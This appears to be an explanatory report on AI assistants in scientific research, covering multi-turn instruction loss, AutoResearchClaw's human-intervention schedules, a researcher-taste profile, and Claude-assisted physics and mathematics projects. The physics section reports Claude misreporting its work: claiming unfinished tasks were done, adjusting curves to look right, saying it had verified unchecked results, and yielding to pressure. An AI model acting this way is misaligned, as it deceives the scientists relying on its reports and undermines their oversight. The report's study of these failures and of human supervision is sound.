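| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is a relative loss, averaged over tasks and models. By the same calculation GPT-4.1 lost 38%, and most of the weaker models lost a similar share.

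### Good runs and bad runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so ten runs of the same task can produce different results. Laban and colleagues measured a model's best-case ability, or "aptitude", as the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Giving the instruction in pieces lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. For GPT-4.1, the 90th percentile fell from 82 to 71, while the 10th percentile fell from 68 to 24.

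This split partly reflects how the measure scores pass-or-fail tasks, which were four of the six. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten gets the maximum score for both aptitude and unreliability, so its success rate can fall a lot without lowering its aptitude score. The figures show that models can often still solve the problem, but a scientist who runs the task only once may not get the solution.

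Trying again is a good strategy for a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, but a scientist analysing new data may have no way to tell which of ten results to trust. Turning down the model's randomness doesn't solve this. At the lowest setting, the gap between good and bad runs was still about 30 points for the two models the researchers tested.

Splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to sharply lower GPT-4o's 10th percentile score. On 31 longer instructions, that score was 81 when the whole instruction came at once, 38 when it came in two pieces and 19 when it came in eight.

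### Early guesses and neglected messages

Judging from the conversation logs, there seem to be several causes. In coding and maths, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model offered a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to fill the gaps with guesses, and it often keeps them after the user has supplied the facts. Its answers also get longer as it patches old attempts instead of starting over. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.

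Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply when the instructions depended on each other, but that unrelated extra turns did little harm. The length of the conversation therefore isn't enough to explain the loss.

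A training experiment suggests that early answers help cause low scores, rather than merely accompanying them. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to wait or ask questions while information was missing, and then to answer as they would have answered a single complete message. On the maths task, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message performance. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from behaviour that training can change, at least in small models on simple problems.

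In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On pass-or-fail tasks, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The average gain over all tasks was only 2.7 points out of 100. Scores rose by 22 points for commands to other software but fell by 13 points for code, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful work.

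### A filter that arrives too late

Data analysis is especially prone to this kind of error, because each step leaves behind tables and labels that later steps reuse. Suppose a scientist has records of 1,000 kidney patients and gives an assistant three instructions, one at a time:

1. Compare the quarter of patients with the highest level of a certain protein with the rest. The assistant labels 250 patients "high".
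2. Adjust for age. The assistant adds age to the model.
3. Leave out patients on dialysis. The assistant deletes 200 patients, 150 of whom had the label "high".

The report now correctly gives a sample of 800 patients, but only 100 of them are labelled "high", when a quarter would be 200. The assistant removed the right patients but kept the labels it had calculated with the dialysis patients included. The report now compares the top eighth with everyone else, and may still call that eighth the top quarter. The scientist could find the mistake by checking the size of each group, but not by checking the sample size alone. If the scientist had given all three instructions together, the assistant would more likely have removed the dialysis patients before labelling anyone.

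For *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 68 data-analysis tasks from public notebooks, with an average of 33 requests per task. The requests change filters and definitions and sometimes return to an earlier version. The researchers also removed some reminders of earlier filters, so the models had to keep track of those filters. They call a failure to update an earlier result a state management error. A cascade error is a later step that is sound in itself but uses the wrong result.

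The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48% of the answers right. Accuracy across the models fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of a task. State management errors, cascade errors and forgotten information together accounted for 52 to 69% of failures, depending on the model. The test shows that models lose track of long analyses, but not how much of the decline comes from giving the instructions piece by piece, because later requests can also depend on more earlier work and no version of the test stated every request in full.

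The timing of questions can also matter when models read papers. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes a test in which models received a document that mixed two research articles. Some models made things up when the questions came after the document, but every model noticed the mixture when the questions came with it.

### Repeating, restating and starting again

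Laban and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on four tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
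| All pieces in one message of a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |

Repeating everything at each turn recovered 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. Restating everything at the end recovered about half, but the model also learned that its earlier answers were wrong and got another try. A scientist often doesn't know that the answer is wrong. Giving the model the same facts in a single message in a new conversation, without the earlier guesses, recovered more than 90% of the loss for both models.

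Telling GPT-4o at the start that the user might leave things out, and that it could ask questions, raised its score only from 59.1 to 60.2.

The result for a new conversation comes from the bulleted-list control, in which no one had to abandon a failing conversation and collect its requirements. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then taking that summary to a new chat. The scientist should read the summary first, since the model may have listed one of its own guesses as a requirement. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) proposes automating the consolidation with a separate component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, and reports that this significantly reduces the loss.

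### How much of the effect remains

In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the original experiment in September 2026 with old and new models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original, so part of the newer models' apparent improvement comes from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Within the new experiment, which gives a fairer comparison, Luna lost 29% less than GPT-4o and Grok lost 15% less, so most of the effect remained in the newer models on these tasks. Neither repetition included GPT-6.

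Results for coding agents point the other way. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, gave 12 current models 61 software tasks in three ways:

| How the requirements arrived | All 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of what had failed | 64.1% | 72.1% |

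These agents could run their code, and every stage gave them another session of work. The stages also divided the job into features that the agents could build one after another, such as adding a menu and then making the connecting lines move with the shapes. In Laban and colleagues' tests, a late fact usually changed the whole answer. They also found no loss on a task that splits easily, translating a document two sentences at a time. Staged requests therefore seem safe when the assistant can finish and check each stage separately. Changing the population partway through a data analysis is riskier because it can invalidate all the earlier work.

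Correction was unreliable even for the coding agents. Only 15.4% of failed stages were fully fixed within two rounds of feedback, and 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed at a later check. The feedback came from automatic tests of every requirement, which are likely to catch far more than a scientist reading a draft would.

Other recent tests are harder to interpret because the user's messages bring new information or the tasks change between turns. In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the best agent fixed 31.9% of software bugs in one turn, and another fixed 81.9% within eight turns. The simulated user gave hints and reported failures along the way, so these results show the value of feedback rather than the effect of scattering instructions across turns. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, but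 the automated judge couldn't see some of the earlier evidence, which may have affected the scores.

Piecemeal instructions may harm searching for sources less than analysing data. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with document searches and found that spreading a question over several turns gave the system more chances to find evidence that a single search had missed. This offset part of the loss, but every search method still did worse than with the original question.

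### Keeping one current request

A scientist who refines a request many times can keep it in a single written statement of the question, population, exclusions and methods, edit that statement after each round, and have the assistant work from the latest version. CohortFlow's structured list of patient criteria is one example. If the corrections exist only in separate messages, the assistant has to piece together the current request from a conversation that also contains its own earlier guesses.

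Adding each new instruction to a list isn't enough if the scientist has changed their mind. The economist who narrowed an insurance study from six states to Florida would need to delete the six states from the request. The pieces in Laban and colleagues' experiments never contradicted each other, and Laban suspects that users who change their minds would see larger losses. In LongDS-Bench, models did best on requests that set up an analysis, worse on those that revised a definition, and worst on those that returned to an earlier version.

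The assistant may also need to rebuild the analysis, because a clean request doesn't remove old labels from its tables. Xu and colleagues cleared the models' stored variables partway through a task. This improved results slightly where a model had been doing badly and worsened them substantially where it had been doing well. But the models had to rebuild their work from the scattered conversation, which is harder than rerunning a saved script from a current statement of the request. None of these studies tested rerunning a script this way.

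In the kidney example, the current statement would be "Among patients not on dialysis, compare the quarter with the highest protein levels to the rest, adjusting for age." It takes a minute to write, and anyone checking the code can look for those steps in that order.

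## AutoResearchClaw: seven schedules of human intervention compared

Keeping one current request tells the assistant what the scientist wants, but the scientist must still decide when and how often to step in. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated research system on ten topics under seven schedules of human input, from none to approval at all 23 stages. The system's papers scored highest with input at six chosen stages. Approval at every stage took almost four times as many interventions, and the papers scored about two points lower out of ten.

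Liu and colleagues conclude that well-placed guidance works better than either full autonomy or constant oversight. Their evidence against full autonomy is fairly good, but their evidence against constant oversight is much weaker because the schedules differed in what the human said as well as in how often the human intervened.

### From an idea to a checked draft

AutoResearchClaw, released in May 2026, turns a research idea into a paper. It searches the literature, forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, analyses the results, writes a draft and checks the citations. After an experiment, it can continue, adjust the experiment and rerun it, or go back to the hypotheses with a record of what failed.

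At two stages, three language-model agents debate. Before the experiments, an "Innovator" proposes bold hypotheses, a "Pragmatist" considers whether the time and hardware allow them, and a "Contrarian" looks for weaknesses. Another agent combines their views into two to four testable hypotheses. After the experiments, an "Optimist", a "Skeptic" and a "Methodologist" review the results in the same way. The debates seem to help, since removing them in a separate test without human input lowered the average score from 5.62 to 4.25.

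The system also keeps a registry of every value its experiments measure. The tables in the draft come straight from the registry, and a program looks up every number in the text. Each number has to match a value from the same experimental condition, which should catch many of the misplaced numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in other agents' papers. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match, the program rejects the paper. If the unmatched number is elsewhere, the program puts a visible placeholder in the text.

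When Liu and colleagues switched the registry off, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

SmartPause estimates the system's uncertainty at each stage and pauses to wait for the scientist when the estimate passes a threshold. The threshold adapts to past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the scientist tends to overrule it and less often where the scientist nearly always approves. According to AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, the system adapts to a scientist's habits after five or more runs and automatically approves stages the scientist has always approved.

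Five approvals are weak evidence that a stage is safe. A stage that goes wrong one time in five will get through five runs without an error 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the scientist notices only a quarter of the errors, they will approve all five runs 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and the pauses may stop. Approving without reading also trains the system not to pause. SmartPause also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and the agent that lost 184 eyes from the Moorfields analysis didn't flag any. Liu and colleagues didn't test SmartPause separately, because the only schedule that used it combined it with six fixed stages.

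### Ten topics, seven schedules

The ten topics are small machine-learning comparisons, such as which way of combining several models works best. The system ran once on each topic under each schedule, for 70 runs in total. Liu and colleagues scripted an expert's interventions instead of using a live person, and the system received them at the scheduled stages. Each finished paper got a score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance.

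| Schedule | Where the scripted expert steps in | Interventions per run | Valid runs | Mean quality of valid runs | Accepted, as a share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25% |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality check | 3 | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 50% |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 3 | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% |
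| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, draft, final quality check | 3 | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50% |
| CoPilot | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design, result analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% |
| Thorough | The boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 42.9% |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 50% |

The acceptance rates leave out 13 invalid runs. Eleven of these stopped at stage 17, where the system refuses to write a paper if it has no usable measurements. Refusing is right, but a scientist who has waited hours and received no paper would call that a failure. Counting accepted papers out of all ten topics therefore makes more sense.

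The next table does this and also shows, over ten runs, the number of interventions per accepted paper beyond the two that Full-Auto produced without help.

| Schedule | Accepted out of ten | Extra papers compared with Full-Auto | Interventions in ten runs | Interventions per extra paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 2 | – | 0 | – |
| Gate-Only | 5 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| CoPilot | 7 | 5 | 60 | 12 |
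| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Post-Experiment | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Step-by-Step | 5 | 3 | 230 | 77 |
| Thorough | 3 | 1 | 80 | 80 |

CoPilot still comes first, but with seven papers against five for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step. Its lead in quality also shrinks if every invalid run gets the lowest possible score of 1. CoPilot's mean then falls from 7.27 to 6.0, while Step-by-Step stays at 5.2 because all its runs were valid.

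Gate-Only used the fewest interventions per extra paper. CoPilot used 30 more interventions than Gate-Only and gained two more papers, or 15 interventions for each. Whether the extra interventions are worthwhile depends on how much the scientist needs the better papers.

The number of interventions per extra paper is uncertain because Liu and colleagues give two sets of counts. Their table lists six interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but their text gives 19 and 29. The higher figures may include SmartPause stops and stages that ran more than once. If these are the true counts per run, CoPilot used 38 interventions for each extra paper, Step-by-Step used 97, and each of the two papers CoPilot gained over Gate-Only took 80. The text also calls Gate-Only the only schedule with ten valid runs, but the table shows ten for Step-by-Step too.

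The number of interventions is a poor measure of human time, since approving a stage can take seconds and rewriting a hypothesis can take half an hour. According to AutoResearchClaw's guide, a run typically takes 30 to 60 minutes of human time. At that rate, ten CoPilot runs would take a scientist five to ten hours, or one to two hours per extra accepted paper. These figures are rough because the guide's co-pilot mode pauses at more stages than the six in the experiment.

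A scientist could also run the system again. In the test that removed components one by one, Liu and colleagues ran each version three times per topic without human input and kept the best result. The complete system produced a paper on each of the ten topics, with a mean score of 5.62. Three papers reached the acceptance score, one more than with single runs, and the 20 extra runs cost $3 to $15 each. Rerunning produced papers on topics that had failed outright, but it produced fewer acceptable papers than three well-placed interventions did.

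### Early comments and late comments

Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment each contain half of CoPilot's stages, so they show what input does at either end of a project.

Early comments can make an experiment feasible. For the topic on combining models, the system planned to test 240 combinations of settings. The scripted expert cut these to 60 and specified which statistical tests to use. Without such a cut, an experiment can reach its time limit with only a fraction of the conditions finished, which may leave nothing to analyse.

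Late comments keep the claims in line with the measurements, because the expert can point out a conclusion that goes beyond the data or a limitation the paper doesn't mention. Post-Experiment produced some of the strongest individual papers, according to Liu and colleagues, but four of its ten runs were invalid, and comments on the analysis can't supply missing measurements.

Each half alone got only one more paper accepted than Full-Auto. Early questions were also the most valuable in IDRBench, but here a paper could still overclaim despite a sound experimental design.

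The counts of valid runs give this explanation some support. In the four schedules where the expert commented on the experiment design, 36 of 40 runs were valid. In Full-Auto and Post-Experiment, where the expert made no comments before the results were available, 14 of 20 were valid. However, Pre-Experiment had no more valid runs than Full-Auto.

Chance matters a lot in these results. Post-Experiment runs follow the same procedure as Full-Auto runs until the system analyses its results at stage 14, yet four Post-Experiment runs were invalid, compared with two Full-Auto runs. Unless the late comments somehow made good measurements unusable, that difference is due to chance. The difference is as large as the gap in accepted papers between CoPilot and Gate-Only.

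Thorough had more than twice as many pauses as Gate-Only but did worse, which may be due to where the pauses fell. If the expert stepped in at the end of each of the pipeline's eight phases, as in the guide's "checkpoint" mode, only the pause after the hypotheses coincided with a CoPilot stage. The expert would have seen the experiment design only after the system had written the code for it.

### Eight methods, one answer

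Topic T10 shows what a well-aimed comment can achieve and what the number registry misses. It concerns cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will work on new data by repeatedly hiding part of the data and testing the model on that part. The system had to find out which way of choosing the hidden part works best when data are scarce.

One measure of a method is its bias, meaning how far its estimate tends to be from the model's true performance:

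*bias = average estimated performance − true performance.*

If a method predicts 85% accuracy on average and the model's true accuracy is 82%, the bias is three percentage points. Bias normally differs at least a little between methods, especially in small samples.

In the Full-Auto run, the system planned to compare eight methods, and all eight had a bias of exactly zero and no variance. Liu and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possible cause is a bug that subtracts each estimate from itself, which would give zero for every method.

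The registry didn't help, because it held a logged value of zero for every method and the paper reported the same zeros. They were real outputs of the experiment, but they couldn't show which method was preferable. A scientist would have received a complete paper with traceable numbers but no answer to the question.

In the CoPilot run, the scripted expert told the system to check that the methods gave different results. The expert also asked whether leave-one-out cross-validation, a slow method that hides one data point at a time, would fit into the available time, and told the system to claim only what the logs supported. The run compared nine procedures and found differences between them. The resulting paper called its findings exploratory, listed its limitations, and scored 8.0, against 4.0 for the Full-Auto paper.

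Some of the improvement may have come from a better debate among the agents rather than from the human comments. In the CoPilot run, the debating agents also brought up the time limit and asked whether the design could detect meaningful differences. The agents in the Full-Auto run accepted their hypotheses without raising either issue. With only one run of each kind, it's impossible to tell how much the comments and the debate each contributed.

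Catching this failure may not have required a person. During the Full-Auto run, an automatic check flagged that the methods had identical results and zero variance, but the system continued anyway. A rule that stops the run after such a warning would have caught the failure. Human attention is more useful for problems that no program has flagged.

### Bare approvals and real comments

Most of the Step-by-Step interventions were bare approvals, which let the system continue but gave it no new information. CoPilot's interventions were mostly comments like those on T10. So the two schedules differ in content as well as frequency, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

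The paper is unclear about which scripted comments Step-by-Step received. Liu and colleagues write that every schedule received the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step covers all six CoPilot stages, so it should have received all of CoPilot's comments plus 17 approvals. If it did, either the approvals made the papers worse or CoPilot scored higher by chance. But the appendix describes CoPilot as the schedule with the most targeted interventions, which suggests that Step-by-Step received fewer useful comments. Its lower score would then be weak evidence about the effect of intervening more often.

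Liu and colleagues favour the idea that approvals do harm by adding noise without information. This is possible, since an agent's score fell when Emami and colleagues forced it to ask questions constantly and answered with automatic messages. However, Step-by-Step and Gate-Only had almost the same results, with ten valid runs and five accepted papers each, and mean scores of 5.19 and 5.03. We would expect this if the useful comments came mainly at the three gates and the other approvals did nothing.

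Two more schedules would help separate the effect of frequent intervention from the effect of approving without comment. One would give bare approvals at CoPilot's six stages, and the other would give CoPilot's exact comments at those stages and bare approvals at the remaining 17. Until someone runs them, the experiment is better evidence against empty approvals than against frequent supervision. A bare approval catches no errors, so by the break-even rule in the first section it isn't worth even the few seconds it takes. A scientist who reads all 23 outputs and comments when something is wrong would be supervising differently from the scripted expert. At each pause, the real system lets them edit the output, add guidance, discuss the problem or return to an earlier stage.

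The samples are also small. CoPilot had seven accepted papers and Step-by-Step had five. If the two were equally good and the runs were independent, a gap of at least two papers would arise by chance about 65% of the time, given 12 acceptances in total. Under the same assumptions, a gap as large as the one between CoPilot and Full-Auto, seven papers to two, would arise about 7% of the time. The quality scores differ in the same direction and are more precise than a count of acceptances, but Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them.

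With scripting, every run gets its input on time and nobody gets tired. But it leaves out most of what makes supervision difficult, because the script already contains the right remark and nobody has to notice the problem, as a live scientist would. If the person who wrote the script had seen autonomous runs fail, the comments also benefited from hindsight. *Agon* (2026), which describes a competing research system, points out that the interventions arrived at predefined stages and that no persistent critic followed the work.

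The scores may also be unreliable. The two scores for T10 came from the system's own quality check at stage 20, where the scripted expert also intervened in the CoPilot run. If all the papers were scored this way, the system was grading its own work, with the expert's help in some schedules. *Agon* cites a test of another system in which language-model reviewers gave manuscripts much higher scores than human experts did.

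A larger test with separate AI graders found a smaller benefit. It covered 25 topics and graded only the experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1. CoPilot scored 0.648 and Full-Auto 0.596. The two scored nearly the same on code (0.968 and 0.938) and on running it successfully (0.578 and 0.562). CoPilot's lead was larger on the analysis of results (0.523 and 0.442), which accounts for almost four-fifths of the total gain. Human input seems to have improved the interpretation of results more than the programming.

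*PaperClaw* (2026) suggests that guidance mainly helps runs that would otherwise fail. One of its autonomous runs and one guided run tied at 7.0 out of 10, while another autonomous run stalled before it had any measured results and scored 3.0. The tied runs were on different topics, so the tie is weak evidence. In AutoResearchClaw, by contrast, CoPilot and Full-Auto had the same number of invalid runs, and the gain came from better papers.

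Future experiments could record what each intervention contained. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, sorts interventions by their role, such as supplying missing scientific information, changing the goal, ruling out a method or stopping the work. A study that reported each type separately, rather than only a total, could show whether ten clarifications help more than ten approvals.

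### Can a record of someone's taste replace them?

If the content of a comment matters more than the act of stopping, a scientist might be able to write the content down once and let the system consult it. AutoResearchClaw already does this in a limited way. It stores lessons from human feedback, failed experiments and repairs, and passes them on to later runs. Each lesson has a severity between 0 and 1 and loses half its weight every 30 days by default:

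*weight = severity × 2^(−days/30).*

A lesson with a severity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two. This decay suits a warning about a faulty software package, but not a lasting preference such as the insurance economist's objection to causal claims, which would be just as valid a year later.

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a more ambitious substitute, kkanbu, a record of one researcher's taste that an AI system can query. The paper's AI system studies how a simulated four-legged robot can learn to cross a room full of obstacles. The robot trains at one obstacle density, and its score combines its success rates at six densities, with two-thirds of the weight on the three highest.

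An earlier version of the system kept refining whichever design had the best score and stopped testing ideas about why the robot failed in crowded rooms. Such a system drifts from what the researcher wanted to learn, though its score may still rise.

Zhang and colleagues made three changes. They introduced experiment cards, on which an agent has to write a prediction, and the result that would refute it, before the experiment starts. Nobody can alter these entries afterwards. The team also divided the work among specialised agents with narrow, mechanical jobs, such as building an experiment or fixing its code. Finally, they added kkanbu, which contains 54 statements about what makes research worthwhile, each with a reason and a level of confidence. One reads, "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me." The researcher taught the system 12 of the statements directly.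 The other 42 came from interviews conducted by a language model, whose results the researcher approved or edited. (The profile also includes a made-up biography, to protect the researcher's privacy.)

Agents consult kkanbu when they choose what to read, design an experiment, decide what to analyse and pick the next direction. The software finds the statements most relevant to the question, and a language model uses them to answer on the researcher's behalf.

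The team ran the system with and without kkanbu to find out what it contributed. Both versions used the cards and the specialised agents and worked on the same 11 lines of research.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that refuted their own hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training alone, out of 100 | 88.48 | 90.96 |
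| Experiments that adjusted the robot's behaviour after training | 5 | 0 |
| Best score with such an adjustment | 92.43 | – |

Neither version drifted, and both recorded most of their hypotheses as wrong. In one experiment without kkanbu, the score rose by 2.6 points, but the system still recorded a failure because the threshold on its card was 3 points. The cards and the other shared structure were apparently enough to keep the system testing ideas, at least in this project.

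The version without kkanbu also produced the best trained robot, using the kind of reasoning the researchers had hoped for. After two failed experiments, it analyzed the demonstrations the robot was learning from. The expert controller never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames, so the robot had no examples of sidestepping to learn from. The system added sidestepping and braking to the demonstrations and retrained the robot, which then scored 12 points higher than the starting design.

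Using kkanbu changed where the system looked for improvements. The researcher's profile names four places to search: the data, the model's design, the training objective, and adjustments after training. Only the version with kkanbu tried all four. One of its adjustments was a filter that changes the robot's movement when it is heading for a collision. Adding the filter to an already trained robot raised the score from 87.5 to 92.4. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the system tried five settings and picked the best one on the same densities that it used for the final score.

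kkanbu's ideas were no more likely to work than those of the other version. Its own proposals included the most expensive failures, and its numerical predictions were often wrong. So the record of taste made the work more faithful to the researcher's stated interests, at least in breadth, without making the hypotheses any more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also credit kkanbu with carrying lessons from one line of research to another. Without it, seven lines separately discovered the problem with the demonstrations before one of them acted on it, and three lines tried the same braking reward a total of four times. But kkanbu's contents were frozen during the project, so it couldn't have stored new results. The lessons must have reached it through the information agents sent with their questions. A shared list of failed experiments, without a model of anyone's taste, might have worked just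 as well.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A different researcher ran each version, so differences between the two people could explain some of the results. The instructions and cards in both versions already reflected much of the same taste, including the emphasis on explanations and crowded rooms. This made it harder for kkanbu to show an advantage, and it leaves unknown how a system with neither the cards nor the instructions would have behaved. The team had planned to give the second version a fixed summary of the researcher's preferences but never built it, so the comparison can't rule out that a page of written preferences would do most of what kkanbu does.

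kkanbu also isn't a reliable judge of when to hand a question back. It flagged nine of its answers as low in confidence. In four of those cases it declined to answer, and in the other five it went ahead with a warning attached. It doesn't check new advice against what it said in earlier sessions either, so two lines of research could receive contradictory guidance.

Adobe Research's *Personalized Auto Research Towards a True AI Co-Scientist* argues that assistants need a stored model of each researcher, because otherwise different people who state the same goal will get essentially the same research. The robot study fits this argument but covers only one person's profile. A stronger test would run the same project with two researchers' profiles and ask each researcher to pick the work they would have wanted, without knowing whose profile produced it. It would also include a version in which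 the researcher answers the questions in person. Zhang and colleagues had no such version, so their study shows what a stored record adds to an unaided system, but not how much is lost when the record replaces the scientist.

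## A physics calculation and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis: expert guidance with and without a mechanical check

In the AutoResearchClaw and robot experiments, a script or a stored profile stood in for the scientist. In two other recent projects, a human expert guided Anthropic's Claude and described the work afterwards. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised a particle physics calculation and found serious mistakes in drafts that looked finished. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Parts of the proof lie outside his expertise, but he could release it because a computer had checked every step.

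Neither project had a comparison group, and Anthropic has an interest in both, since it employs Alpöge and published Schwartz's account. But Schwartz reports his failures in unusual detail, and outsiders have checked Alpöge's proof.

### A calculation with text prompts only

Schwartz's *Vibe physics* (2026) describes an experiment from the last two weeks of December 2025. He picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself, of the kind he would give a second-year graduate student. Colliding electrons and positrons produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. The usual approximation for this number breaks down at a kink called the Sudakov shoulder, and Claude had to correct the prediction there.

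A simplified example shows what goes wrong. Physicists often calculate a quantity as a series of corrections that should get smaller. Near a kink, the corrections can contain a large logarithm L, so that the series looks like

*1 − αL² + (αL²)²/2 − …*

where α is the strength of the force. If α is 0.1 and L is 5, the first two terms give −1.5 and the first three give about 1.6, neither of which can be a probability. The full series adds up to e^(−2.5), or 0.08. Resummation means adding up the most important terms of the whole series instead of stopping after a few. In the real problem, the physicist first has to derive a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that can be worked out separately.

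Schwartz first gave several leading models a one-paragraph prompt asking for the whole paper, and all of them failed. He then limited himself to typing instructions to Claude. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in answers from GPT and Gemini. The three models drafted and merged a plan with 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved a summary of each task in a separate file, so it could look up earlier results instead of relying on a long conversation.

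By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Getting the results right took about another week. The project went through 110 drafts and took 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time, or about half an hour per draft. Schwartz also counts 51,248 messages, but most were probably between Claude and its own tools, since his hours would allow only about four seconds for each.

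Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, which makes the project six to eleven times faster. He would have needed one to two years with a student, but part of that time would have gone into training the student.

### Drafts that looked finished

| What Claude produced | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| An announcement that it was ready for the second stage | It had done 7 of the 14 tasks in the first |
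| A smooth curve with a convincing uncertainty band | It had dropped one source of uncertainty and adjusted the curve to look better |
| A natural-looking factorization formula | It had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it |
| A rule for how low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter | It had asserted a linear effect without deriving it, and the effect is quadratic |
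| Documents "verifying" the paper's formulas | They contained coefficients that weren't in the paper |

Refinement can make a plot look better without improving the science. Schwartz wanted the theory to agree with a simulation, and Claude adjusted parameters until the curves matched instead of looking for the actual errors. After a few days of corrections, Claude could find no more mistakes when Schwartz asked, but the plot with the uncertainty band was still wrong.

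The error in the factorization formula was the most damaging because every later result depended on it. Schwartz didn't notice it right away, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then fixed it with a short prompt telling Claude which part was wrong and asking it to derive that part again. If such an error takes three hours to find on average, a half-hour check has only a 15% chance of catching it, according to the formula in the first section.

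Asking Claude to check its own work helped, but Schwartz had to ask repeatedly because it tended to stop after finding one error. It also said it had verified things it hadn't checked. When he pressed it hard on one point, it eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want. A scientist who keeps objecting until the assistant agrees may therefore learn little from the agreement.

GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But Schwartz found a few cases where all three models missed the same terms.

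Standard tests from the field were more useful. For example, a resummed formula has to reproduce the first few corrections that physicists can calculate directly. If the direct calculation begins 1 − 2αL² and the resummed formula is e^(−3αL²), which begins 1 − 3αL², there is a mistake. Each of these tests exposed bugs. Claude could run one in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to run.

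He is confident that the final paper is correct, and other physicists are using it. Publication alone would be weaker evidence. The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* discusses an article in *Physics Letters B* based on an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim examined the article and concluded that it was nonsense, but even he took a while to see this.

### Where Claude overtook the mathematician

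The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge writes in his announcement that he had planned since he was a student to work on the hypothesis one day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, dates the work from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

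The proof derives from Stepanov's argument for a simpler version of the problem in which, roughly, polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points a set can contain by constructing a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, so the set has at most D points. If each point is a zero m times over, as 2 is a triple zero of (x − 2)³, there are at most D/m points, so a higher multiplicity m gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians find multiplicity by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

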